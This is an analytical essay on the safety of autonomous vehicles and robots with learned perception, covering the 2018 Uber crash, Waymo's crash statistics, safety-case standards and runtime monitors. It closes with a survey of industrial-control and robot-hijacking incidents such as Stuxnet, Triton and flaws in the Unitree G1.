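### The crash in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct Herzberg's death in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). On the evening of 18 March 2018 the car, a modified Volvo, was on its second lap of an 11-mile test route in Tempe. It was travelling at about 44 miles an hour when Herzberg walked her bicycle across the road, under streetlights and away from any crossing.

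| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Along the next lane or standing still | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
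| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, action delayed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm, plan to slow gradually |

The predictions follow from the software's rules. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane. It assigned no direction to an unknown object, so it treated the object as stationary. Each new classification also discarded the record of Herzberg's earlier movement, so the software could not detect that she was crossing. It might have predicted the crossing from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. It also had no rule that people might cross the road away from a crosswalk.

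Once the software recognised an emergency, it waited a second to screen out false alarms. The car could then brake at up to 7 metres per second squared if this would prevent the crash. If hard braking could at most make the crash less severe, the car sounded an alarm, slowed down gently and left the rest to the operator.

A rough calculation shows what the second rule may have cost. With 1.2 seconds to go, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres a second and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from that moment would have cut its speed there to √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres a second, or 18 miles an hour. It actually hit her at 39. The car would also have arrived about 0.4 seconds later, enough time for someone walking at 1.4 metres a second to cover nearly 0.6 metres. Macrae cites a press report that, by the police's calculation, Herzberg needed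 another 2.1 feet, or 0.64 metres, to get clear. She might have been struck a glancing blow, or narrowly missed. (This assumes that the brakes come on at once, whereas Uber had also limited how abruptly they could do so.)

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated the crash with its system switched on, the car missed Herzberg in 17 out of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but the NTSB reports that an independent test on a closed track had a similar outcome.

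The operator, who was supposed to be the last safeguard, was streaming a television programme on her phone. She had spent about a third of the drive looking down, and looked up a second before the impact. Investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and avoid the crash.

Her lapse was predictable. Each car had carried two operators until the previous autumn, when Uber removed one so that it could run more cars. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber had no safety department and nobody whose only job was to assess the risks of testing. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, weak state oversight and Herzberg's own crossing,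 possibly under the influence of drugs, as contributing factors.

Macrae looks at earlier events at Uber, drawing partly on press reports based on company sources. According to these, Uber was trying to launch a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018. In November 2017 it set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and a few days later its engineers disabled emergency braking. Uber sometimes took days to review near misses, including one in which a car drove on the pavement. Shortly before the crash, a manager recommended driving the cars no more than necessary. Macrae concludes that a company should limit its testing to the amount it can learn from. This seems right, though Macrae calls the analysis provisional because it rests on a single crash.

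### Old causes and machine perception

Accident investigators from other industries would recognize much of this. Uber disabled the Volvo's braking system, the company at Bhopal switched off the plant's refrigeration, and the Therac-25's maker removed its interlocks. Each company had a technical or commercial reason for removing the safeguard, but none replaced it with an equally good one.

People who supervise automation lose concentration in other industries too. The NTSB cites evidence from air traffic control, aviation and the grounding of a passenger ship, and research showing that people detect failures less well when failures are rare. This makes an improving robot harder to supervise. If it needs help every mile, the operator has good reason to watch the road, but if it needs help once in 10,000 miles, months may pass without a reason to look up. (Whether the law should blame an operator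 in that position is a separate question.)

Uber's weak safety management is also familiar. So is the delayed braking, because designers of alarms have always had to choose between false alarms and missed alarms.

The causes tied to machine perception are harder to classify. Engineers, not training data, were responsible for the rule that discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, and engineers also failed to allow for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Leveson and Turner describe omissions of this sort. These ones were not hard to foresee, since Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators trained for jaywalkers. Macrae uses Perrow's ideas to explain how one failure led to the next, and the system was certainly tightly coupled. But a system accident in Perrow's sense should surprise people who understand the system. Most of the interactions in Tempe were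 written into the design, and an analyst using Leveson's method could have asked in advance what the car would do if an object's classification kept changing.

Uber corrected these rules within months. The new software kept an object's history when its classification changed, allowed for jaywalkers and braked hard even when braking could only reduce the impact of a collision. In Uber's simulation, the new software classified Herzberg correctly and began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. That result is encouraging, but the test was easier to pass because Uber already knew the crash in detail.

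The Uber car's software repeatedly failed to recognise a woman pushing a bicycle, though the car reported no sensor failure and its lidar and radar detected something in the right place. On the 737 MAX, by contrast, the sensor reading itself was false, and comparing it with the second sensor's reading would have revealed the problem. A second lidar on the Uber car would probably have confirmed that there was an object in the road without making it any clearer what the object was.

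### Driverless trains

London's Docklands Light Railway has carried passengers on driverless trains since 1987. In April 1991, a train under automatic control collided at a junction with one driven by hand. McDermid and colleagues still credit the railway with a good safety record, but they give no figures.

Autonomy doesn't seem to be dangerous in itself, since these trains are autonomous without being dangerous. The railway's designers removed most of the need for perception. With a fixed track, signals and barriers, a train doesn't have to distinguish a woman with a bicycle from a car.

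An open environment is dangerous even without autonomy. Drivers killed more than 6,000 pedestrians on American roads in 2018, while automated test cars killed one, though there were too few test cars for these totals to show which is safer per mile. But human drivers rarely mistake a pedestrian five seconds ahead under streetlights for a vehicle. The danger specific to driverless cars comes from combining autonomy with an open environment, because the machine then has to recognise things that its designers couldn't list.

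Uber had restricted its cars to roads that it had mapped in detail, but pedestrians could still walk onto them. The central reservation that Herzberg crossed had a pattern of bricks that looked like a footpath, next to signs telling pedestrians not to cross. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on, and Uber resumed testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles an hour. Both measures made the road slightly more like a railway without requiring the car to recognise anyone.

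Such measures work best where somebody controls the site. A warehouse can mark out lanes for robots and keep visitors away, and a hospital can send its delivery robots through service corridors. A city can't do the same with all its streets without shutting out the people who use them.

### The cause test

By the cause test, most of what led to Herzberg's death clearly does not differ in kind from the failures of earlier automated systems. Those systems had already harmed people through incomplete specifications, missing safeguards and supervisors who were not ready to step in. They had also acted on false information about the world.

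It is harder to judge whether the misclassification is new. It has at least one precedent, from 1983, when a Soviet military warning system reported an American missile attack after its satellites detected sunlight reflected from clouds. The duty officer judged the report a false alarm, so the error didn't lead to a launch. A sceptic can fairly say that a driverless car combines this old kind of error with an old kind of automatic command. Someone who thinks robots are different can reply that no earlier machine had to classify everything on a public street several times a second and act on the result.

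One precedent is enough to fail the strict test, so by that test the sceptic is right. Even so, a learned component changes what investigators can find after a failure. They could trace the lost tracking history to a rule, which Uber's engineers could rewrite. The classifier was probably learned, and if so, no such rule explains its mistake. The engineers could retrain it with more pictures of people pushing bicycles, but that might make it worse at recognising something else.

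## Can a robot with learned behaviour be shown to be safe?

Retraining the Uber car's classifier would not have shown whether the new version was safe. Engineers check that older machines are safe by comparing the finished product with a written specification. A learned component has no such specification, so they need other evidence.

### Specifications and training data

Suppose a power press has to stop within 0.2 seconds when a hand breaks its light curtain. The engineers might allow the curtain 0.02 seconds to react, the controller 0.03 and the brake 0.15. They write these limits down, design each part to meet its own limit, and test first the parts and then the whole press. If the press takes 0.25 seconds to stop, they can time each part to find which one is too slow. Engineers call this procedure the V-model, because diagrams of it run down one side from the requirements to the parts,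 and up the other from tests of the parts to tests of the whole.

Methods like this have worked very well. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), an expert committee's report, gives airliners as an example. At the 2022 accident rate, someone who took one flight a day would fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

For a learned pedestrian detector, engineers can't write down an equivalent of the 0.2 seconds. They can require it to find pedestrians, but nobody has a definition of a pedestrian that a program could check against an image's pixels. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, call the concept "inherently unspecifiable". Instead, developers collect images, people mark the pedestrians in them, and the training process adjusts the software until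 its answers match most of the marks.

The National Academies therefore treat the training examples as the component's specification. This specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible picture. Engineers have to assume that a new picture will get an answer similar to those for the training pictures it resembles, but learned software doesn't always behave that way.

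The marks may also be wrong, because people can label the same data inconsistently. Shahbeigi and Hawkins mention an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average agreed with their earlier labels only 81% of the time. Pedestrians are presumably easier to label than web pages, but labellers still have to decide whether a woman pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian, a cyclist or both.

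Engineers also find it hard to trace a requirement to the part of a learned system that meets it. In a press, they can point to the brake. A trained network may contain millions of numbers, and usually no identifiable group of them is responsible for recognising people in wheelchairs. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from a British engineering institution, concludes that developers build such software differently from how conventional safety standards recommend, and that engineers will have to use alternative arguments where the two differ.

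### How learned perception goes wrong

A delivery robot that learned to recognise people from pictures taken in one hospital will make mistakes even in that hospital. Some of its camera pictures will be dark or blurred, and training tends to favour common cases over rare ones. The software may also have learned to rely on the wrong clue. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on the snow in the background of the bear pictures. The robot's detector might similarly rely on hospital gowns, and the engineers wouldn't notice if every patient in their test pictures wore one.

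The error rate may rise when the robot moves to another hospital, even though its software is the same. The National Academies give the example of medical imaging systems trained at a university hospital and then used at one with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans. Cases that were rare in the training data become common, and the software handles those worst. Similar problems arise when a robot trained in simulation enters a real building. Even changing the shape of a robot's gripper can make the robot much worse at picking things up.

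The robot will also encounter things that were not in its training pictures, such as a visitor on a new type of scooter. Ideally it would recognise the scooter as unfamiliar and keep its distance. But a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. If height was enough to tell people from trolleys, the network may not detect what is unusual about the scooter and may, with high confidence, classify the visitor as a trolley.

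Designers can try to avoid these problems by keeping the robot in its operating domain, for example well-lit corridors without stairs. The robot then has to detect when it has left that domain, often with the same imperfect perception. Suppose it spends one hour in 1,000 outside the domain, and its detector is right in 99% of the hours, inside or outside. In 100,000 hours:

| Where the robot is | Hours | Alarms | No alarm |
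|---|---|---|---|
| Outside its domain | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Inside its domain | 99,900 | 999 | 98,901 |

Ten out of eleven alarms are false, so the staff may stop responding to them. A less sensitive detector would give fewer false alarms but miss more real departures.

Engineers can't reliably measure in advance how well such detectors work. They can leave some unusual objects out of the training data and test whether the detector flags them, but this only covers objects that somebody thought of. The National Academies say nobody can check before deployment whether these objects are typical of what the robot will meet.

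A component with a known error rate can be part of a safe machine if the rest of the machine allows for its errors. If a car can't identify something 100 metres ahead, it can slow down and look again from closer range, as the National Academies suggest. This requires the software to estimate its uncertainty accurately, so that when it reports 99% confidence, it is right 99% of the time. They also recommend dividing the operating domain into scenarios and setting an accuracy target for each, so that good results in common scenarios don't hide bad ones in rare scenarios.

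More data usually helps, but the amount needed rises steeply as the error rate falls. If the error rate halves each time the developers collect four times as many pictures, reducing it from one in 100 to one in 10,000 takes 10,000 times as many pictures.

### Thousands of robot-years

If engineers can't show from a robot's design that it is safe, they can try to show it by testing the robot for long enough. Suppose it fails dangerously at an average rate of λ times an hour, and the failures are independent. The chance that it runs for n hours without a dangerous failure is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. So if the robot runs for n hours without one, the engineers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. If the rate were higher, they would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no dangerous failures.

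| Failure rate to show | Failure-free hours needed | Robot-years of continuous running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 |

The safety functions of most factory robots have to meet a grade whose strict end is one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. To show that rate, 1,000 robots would have to run day and night for nearly three and a half years without a dangerous failure. If one robot did fail dangerously, the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of hours tested, and the engineers would need 47 million hours in total.

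The same arithmetic applies to conventional machines, but engineers have an established way to reduce the testing, which is to split the claim into parts. Suppose they want to show that two barriers together fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Testing the pair would take 30,000 demands without a failure. If the barriers are independent, engineers need only show that each fails no more than once in 100 demands, which takes about 300 demands per barrier without a failure. They usually argue for independence from their knowledge of the design, but they have much less of that knowledge when both barriers contain learned components.

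The calculation also holds only if the robot stays the same during the test. If a company has 1,000 robots running around the clock and updates their software every month, the robots run each version for a total of about 720,000 hours. At best, this is enough to show a failure rate below one in 240,000 hours, a limit about 40 times higher than the required one in 10 million. To show the required rate within a month, the company would need about 42,000 robots.

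Strictly, then, every update resets the count to zero. This rule is too strict for small changes to a conventional program, because engineers can often trace which functions a change affects. They can't do this after retraining a learned component. The company can compare how the old and new versions respond to recorded situations, but that provides no evidence about situations that weren't recorded.

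Carmakers who count crash-free miles have the same difficulty. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues) summarises what safety experts discussed at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German research centre, in April 2024. The experts had seen companies drive a certain distance without a crash while a safety driver was on board, then extrapolate to driving without a safety driver. A single crash undermines this reasoning, but a manufacturer may argue that the crash was a freak event or that the next version has fixed the cause. The experts proposed starting with the confidence that a strong safety case justifies, then raising or lowering it as evidence from driving accumulates. This reduces the mileage needed, but only if the safety case was sound.

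### The record of a driverless fleet

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, applied the same formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. American roads saw about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

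One company has now driven nearly that far. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes the following comparison:

| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% fewer |
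| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% fewer |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires, regardless of who was at fault. It takes the human figures from police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. About 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be roughly 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

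The figure for serious injuries is based on very few crashes. Waymo's cars had about three, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be almost three times the observed rate, but that would still be about 85% below the human rate.

Waymo's record does not quite provide the demonstration that Kalra and Paddock had in mind. Its table combines deaths with serious injuries, and a single death would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles. The software also changed over the distance driven, so the record covers several versions, not just the current one.

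An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, supports the general result. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers between 2021 and 2024, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. According to Collision Repair Mag, the researchers found 64 such crashes in almost 50 million Waymo miles, compared with 900,509 in about 222 billion miles driven by people.

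The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but 35% lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests this gap may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. The average human driver in the study would have had about two crashes over that distance, so one more or fewer would have changed the result greatly.

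Critics question whether Waymo's cars should be compared with the average driver. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that the cars carry expensive sensors, while the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers. On this view, the comparison mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so it can't calculate their crash rate in the same way. The comparison with all drivers is right for estimating how many injuries the cars prevent, but it doesn't show that they drive better than a careful person in a new car.

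Infobae also quotes Philip Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, who says that such dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. For example, the closed-lane incidents in construction zones that autumn injured nobody and so would not appear in Waymo's injury figures.

Waymo uses a separate safety case to decide whether to release each version of its cars. It treats the crash data as a later check on that decision, and does not claim that the data show its cars to be safe enough. People on the road were therefore exposed to the cars before anyone had the data. Participants in the Dagstuhl seminar disagreed about whether it is responsible to run cars without a safety driver while still, in effect, testing them.

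Few other robot makers could copy this approach. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* explains that the researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies don't have to publish comparable mileage. Most robot makers also have much smaller fleets. A firm with 200 hospital robots, each running 6,000 hours a year, would need 25 years to collect 30 million hours of operation.

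### Building a safety case for learned software

A safety case can combine test results with other kinds of evidence. McDermid and colleagues at York describe two linked processes for building one, SACE for the whole robot and AMLAS for its learned components.

SACE starts with the robot's surroundings. For a meal-delivery robot, the engineers would describe the corridors, the lighting and the people, then look for dangerous scenarios, such as a patient lying on the floor round a corner. They decide how the robot should stay safe in each scenario, turn these decisions into requirements for its parts and check the design against them. They also plan for broken components and for situations outside the operating domain. Finally, they test the robot in simulation and in real corridors.

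One requirement might be that the robot detects a person on the floor at least 999 times in 1,000. AMLAS covers how a learned detector can meet it. The engineers work out how accurate the detector must be in dim light or when the person is partly hidden, and what pictures it needs for training. After training, they test it on pictures that its developers have not used, and then again on the robot's own hardware. By the same formula as before, showing 999 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 pictures without a miss, and pictures of the same person in the same position don't count separately.

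McDermid and colleagues report that engineers have used AMLAS for a satellite system that detects wildfires. Another group, none of whom had helped to develop AMLAS, used it for an emergency braking system that protects pedestrians. But McDermid and colleagues admit that their approach does not specify precisely how much evidence a safety case needs. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (Hawkins also co-wrote the York paper) add that neither process explains in detail how to write or judge safety requirements for a learned component. In the example, somebody still has to decide whether 999 in 1,000 is good enough and whether the pictures represent the corridor.

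### Standards for harm without a fault

Older safety standards deal mainly with faults, such as a welded contact or an error in a program. Several newer documents cover systems that cause harm while working as built, or that contain learned components:

| Document | What it contributes | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448, for road vehicles | A search for situations that a working system can't handle | That the search has found them all, or how much risk may remain |
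| UL 4600, for autonomous products | Topics that a safety case should cover, with evidence for each claim | That a product meets a fixed level of safety |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, for AI in safety functions | A way to sort AI uses by how well existing standards can deal with them | That a product complies, since it contains guidance and no requirements |
| ISO/PAS 8800, for AI in road vehicles | Safety requirements and data management for learned components | What error rate is acceptable, or anything specific to robots other than vehicles |

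ISO 21448 divides situations into known and unknown, and into safe and dangerous. Engineers should use testing and analysis to find unknown dangerous situations so that they can make them safe. The delivery robot's engineers might discover this way that their scanner doesn't detect a person lying on the floor. But they can only estimate how many dangerous situations remain unknown. The Dagstuhl seminar also found the standard notoriously ambiguous about how to assess learned components.

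ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI into three groups: AI that engineers can develop under existing safety standards, AI that needs additional measures, and AI for which no adequate measures are known. A small learned function whose behaviour engineers can check completely might fall into the first group, while a large network that recognises people would be much harder to place there. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to turn this guidance into requirements. Requirements would make it easier to check whether a manufacturer had followed the procedure, but requiring a manufacturer to collect representative data doesn't establish that the data are representative.

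### A simple monitor around a learned controller

Engineers can avoid much of the problem by making safety independent of the learned component. A simple monitor, like the governor proposed for robots on hazardous sites, can override any command that breaks a fixed rule. For the delivery robot, the monitor might enforce the earlier rule that the robot must always be able to stop within the floor its scanner shows to be clear.

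Because the monitor follows a short written rule, engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that it applies the rule correctly to every possible input. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) describes such a design for a small wheeled robot that inspects a room containing radioactive material. A conventional control system drives the robot, while a separate, mathematically verified monitor checks whether the robot is following its safety rules and takes corrective action if it isn't.

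The proof covers the monitor's logic but not the readings it receives. If the scanner's beam passes through a glass door, the monitor will correctly apply its rule to a wrong distance and allow a dangerous speed. The inspection robot's mission also assumes that somebody has supplied a detailed map of the inspection points and that radiation in the room stays stable, and no proof about the software can guarantee either.

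A monitor also can't check everything, since no short rule can confirm that the robot has correctly recognised a child. The Dagstuhl participants thought rule-based monitors would be unlikely to work for some learned components. They also saw no settled way to resolve conflicts between the monitor and the component. If the monitor always overrides the component, it may restrict the robot so much that the component is hardly worth having. A learned monitor could recognise more, but engineers would then have to show that the monitor was safe.

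This limitation is more serious for robots that run on large vision-language models. Developers train such a model on text and pictures, much of it from the internet, and then on examples of robot movements, so that it can turn a camera picture and a spoken instruction into actions. Google DeepMind's RT-2 was an early example in 2023. The broad training may help the robot handle unfamiliar objects. But if the training data are the specification, most of the specification is now material that other people produced for other purposes. AMLAS begins by defining the component's role, such as detecting objects, but a robot that accepts any instruction has no such narrow role.

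A monitor can still limit the speed and force of a robot with learned behaviour, which guards against many of the injuries in the accident records. But it can't detect that a robot told to tidy a kitchen is gently pouring bleach into a drinking bottle.

### Does learning disrupt safety engineering?

The York group holds that autonomy "does not subvert existing safety processes", while the Dagstuhl seminar report states that learning is widely accepted to be "disruptive" for safety engineering. Two of the York authors, Radu Calinescu and Philippa Ryan, helped record the seminar's discussions, even though the two positions sound incompatible.

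The two sides disagree less than their wording suggests, because the York group is mainly defending principles that apply to a whole system, such as that engineers should still look for hazards and for single parts whose failure would cause an accident. The seminar's report agrees that using learned software for some components should not radically change safety work at the level of the whole system.

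The seminar's main worry is about the learned components. Engineers know that metal fatigues and contacts weld shut, and that a conventional program follows its logic, so they know what to test. Troubitsyna and colleagues say that nobody has a comparable theory of how learned models work or fail. They recommend using such models first where a failure would do little harm, and learning from the experience. The York position is therefore convincing if the rest of the system can make the component's failures harmless. But when a failure to recognise somebody can kill them, good principles for the whole system don't supply the missing evidence about the component.

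In September 2024, representatives of six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including the Health and Safety Executive, the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Civil Aviation Authority, discussed autonomous inspection robots with researchers in Manchester. One question was whether such a robot should have a different safety case from a machine with a human operator. Participants answered in mixed groups, and Abeywickrama and colleagues keep the answers anonymous, so the answers are not the official views of any regulator.

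All four groups wanted the safety case to cover more. The railway group pointed out that a robot has to deal with trespassers, whom human operators can often manage better, and wanted highly reliable safety systems to prevent collisions. The nuclear group preferred to limit claims about autonomy to the autonomous parts, use proven technology elsewhere and add hardware that compensates for software errors. They also noted that mapping errors could make the robot miss part of an inspection, which would leave a hazard in the plant even though the robot had hurt nobody. The underwater group emphasised accountability after a failure and perception without human oversight. The drone group thought autonomy would reduce human error but worried about the machine's decisions in uncertain conditions.

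All of these answers keep the safety case, which supports the York group's position. But Abeywickrama and colleagues also conclude that traditional testing methods are often inadequate for systems that learn and adapt, which is close to the seminar's position. The evidence that participants expected includes proof that the AI and the safety system are independent of each other. This requirement is familiar from chemical plants, and a robot can meet it more easily if its safety system doesn't have to recognise people.

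### The method test for learned behaviour

Established safety engineering can be extended to a robot whose learned component can't do serious harm, either because the robot is slow and light or because a simple monitor restricts it. Engineers can then argue that the robot is safe based largely on the parts they understand.

The attempt to show that a robot is safe comes much closer to failing when safety depends on recognising people in uncontrolled surroundings. Engineers can't derive the failure rate from the design, and they can't run one version for long enough to measure it. The National Academies conclude that learned components are not yet good enough for safety-critical work, because their statistical methods give too little weight to rare events and can't guarantee steady performance in all conditions.

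Regulators approve medicines without fully understanding how they work. They rely on trials, then watch for side effects too rare to have shown up earlier. Waymo's record is similar evidence, and it strongly supports the claim that its cars have injured fewer people per mile than human drivers. But a medicine's formula stays the same after approval, while a robot's software may change every month. People in a drug trial have also agreed to take part, which other road users have not.

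The precedent shows that people can accept a product on statistical evidence if they gather enough of it and keep monitoring the product. That seems feasible for a large fleet of cars doing one job under close supervision. But nobody can yet show in advance that a few hundred robots doing many different jobs among the public, with no simple safeguard to fall back on, are as safe as established standards require a factory machine to be.

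## Is a robot easier to turn against people than a plant?

Crash records such as Waymo's cover accidents, so nobody can use them to work out what would happen if someone took control of the cars and tried to hurt people.

### Accidents and attacks

Engineers use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against attacks. *Robot Hazards* (Alzola Kirschgens, Zamalloa Ugarte and colleagues, 2018) describes safety as limiting the damage a robot does to its surroundings, and security as stopping the surroundings from disturbing the robot. This definition of security is slightly too wide, because rain can also disturb a robot, whereas an attack requires someone who intends it. Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues work for a robot-security company, so they have a stake in the subject. But they are right that poor security undermines safety, because anyone who can change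 a robot's software can disable any safety functions that run on it.

Failure probabilities don't measure the risk from an attacker. The reactor in the earlier example had an accident only once in 100,000 years because three events, the overheating and the failure of each barrier, had to coincide by chance. An attacker who has got into all three systems can switch off both barriers and then overheat the reactor, so the accident no longer depends on a coincidence. This resembles a common-cause failure, except that the attacker has looked for the common cause deliberately.

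An attacker can also choose when to cause harm. Suppose a hospital robot holds hot tea above a patient for ten minutes a day. A random fault has a 1 in 144 chance of happening during those minutes, but an attacker who controls the robot can wait for them.

Robots that run the same software share its security flaws, and anyone who learns of a flaw can use it on any robot that still has it. A safety integrity level only limits how often a safety function fails by chance, so it doesn't measure security. The industrial security standard IEC 62443 instead grades systems by the skill and resources of the attacker they should withstand. These grades are useful, but they can't be used alone to estimate deaths per year, because that number also depends on how many people want to attack.

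In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety and fewer concerned cybersecurity.

### Stuxnet

Security researchers discovered the malicious program Stuxnet in 2010. Its apparent target was the plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges enrich uranium. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, infer from inspectors' reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Normally, up to 10% of the machines broke each year. At that rate, only about 220 of the 8,692 installed would have failed in three months. Albright and colleagues consider Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation, since a batch of badly made centrifuges could also have failed.

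According to Langner's *To kill a centrifuge*, Stuxnet contained two attacks on the centrifuges at Natanz. The later one changed their speed. The earlier one took over the system that protected them from excess pressure and used it to raise the pressure, while the operators' screens showed a recording of normal readings. Engineers usually worry that a protection layer will do nothing when needed, but here the attackers set it up to cause damage while appearing to work.

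Stuxnet reached the plant's control system even though the system had no internet connection. Albright and colleagues think that staff may have unknowingly carried it in on a removable drive. The attackers' restraint probably limited the damage. Langner argues that they could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once but chose to wear them out early instead, so that the attack would stay hidden. Albright and colleagues add that safety systems outside Stuxnet's control may have saved some centrifuges. There are no reports that anyone was hurt.

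### Triton

In 2017, the attackers behind the Triton malware broke into a petrochemical plant in the Middle East and targeted a system that protects people. Hart Energy reports that the British government placed the plant in Saudi Arabia, and that earlier accounts had identified it as the Petro Rabigh complex on the Red Sea. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how the attackers moved through the company's office and plant networks to the safety controllers, which are meant to shut the plant down in an emergency.

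The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that a programmer at a Russian defence research institute and his co-conspirators designed Triton to make the safety system operate unsafely while appearing to run normally. This allegation comes from an indictment, not a court's findings. The controllers monitored burners and sulfur recovery, and Dark Reading explains that a malfunction there could have caused explosions and released toxic gas.

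Triton contained bugs, however. Several controllers detected an anomaly and put the plant into its safe state, and the investigation that followed uncovered the malware. The plant escaped harm partly by luck, but also because its designers had given it a safe state and set the controllers to default to it when they detected a problem. Cutting the power in response to suspicious software would be less safe for a humanoid robot, because it would fall over.

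### Weaknesses in robots

Researchers have found ways to take over many kinds of robot, including industrial ones. Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues cite work by the security firm IOActive, which found that an attacker could take over arms made by Universal Robots, a leading maker of robots that work beside people. IOActive saw no sign at the time that the maker had acted.

More recent disclosures concern robots that walk or roll. Piacente (2026), in *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad*, describes a 2025 audit of the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree that some police departments use. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) covers researcher Olivier Laflamme's later work on the G1's education model. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) covers a robot dog that armed forces use and a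 brand of robot vacuum cleaner, and Newsbomb's *Ισπανία: Μηχανικός απέκτησε τον έλεγχο σε 7.000 ρομποτικές σκούπες παγκοσμίως* (2026) reports on another vacuum cleaner.

| Robot | What researchers found | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 (2025) | Flaws that recur from unit to unit, and status data going out every five minutes without the operator's knowledge | Unitree replied once, then stopped |
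| Unitree G1 EDU (2026) | Somebody within Bluetooth range could take full control of the computer that moves the robot | Unitree fixed its cloud service in July and released new software in September |
| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 (2026) | Anyone on the robot dog's internal network could steer it without a login, and an attacker could lock out the real operator | No fix reported by December |
| Shark vacuum cleaners (2026) | The credentials from one machine could command others | The maker fixed it centrally in July |
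| DJI Romo vacuum cleaners (2026) | An owner who wanted to steer his own machine with a games controller reached about 7,000 others | DJI says it has fixed this |

Laflamme also showed that one G1 could pass the attack on to another, though he tried this only with two robots in one room. In late August, The Hacker News could not confirm a fixed version of the robot's software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the September version is said to block the attack, but that Laflamme has not checked it. He praised Unitree for responding quickly, which suggests the company had become easier to deal with since the 2025 audit.

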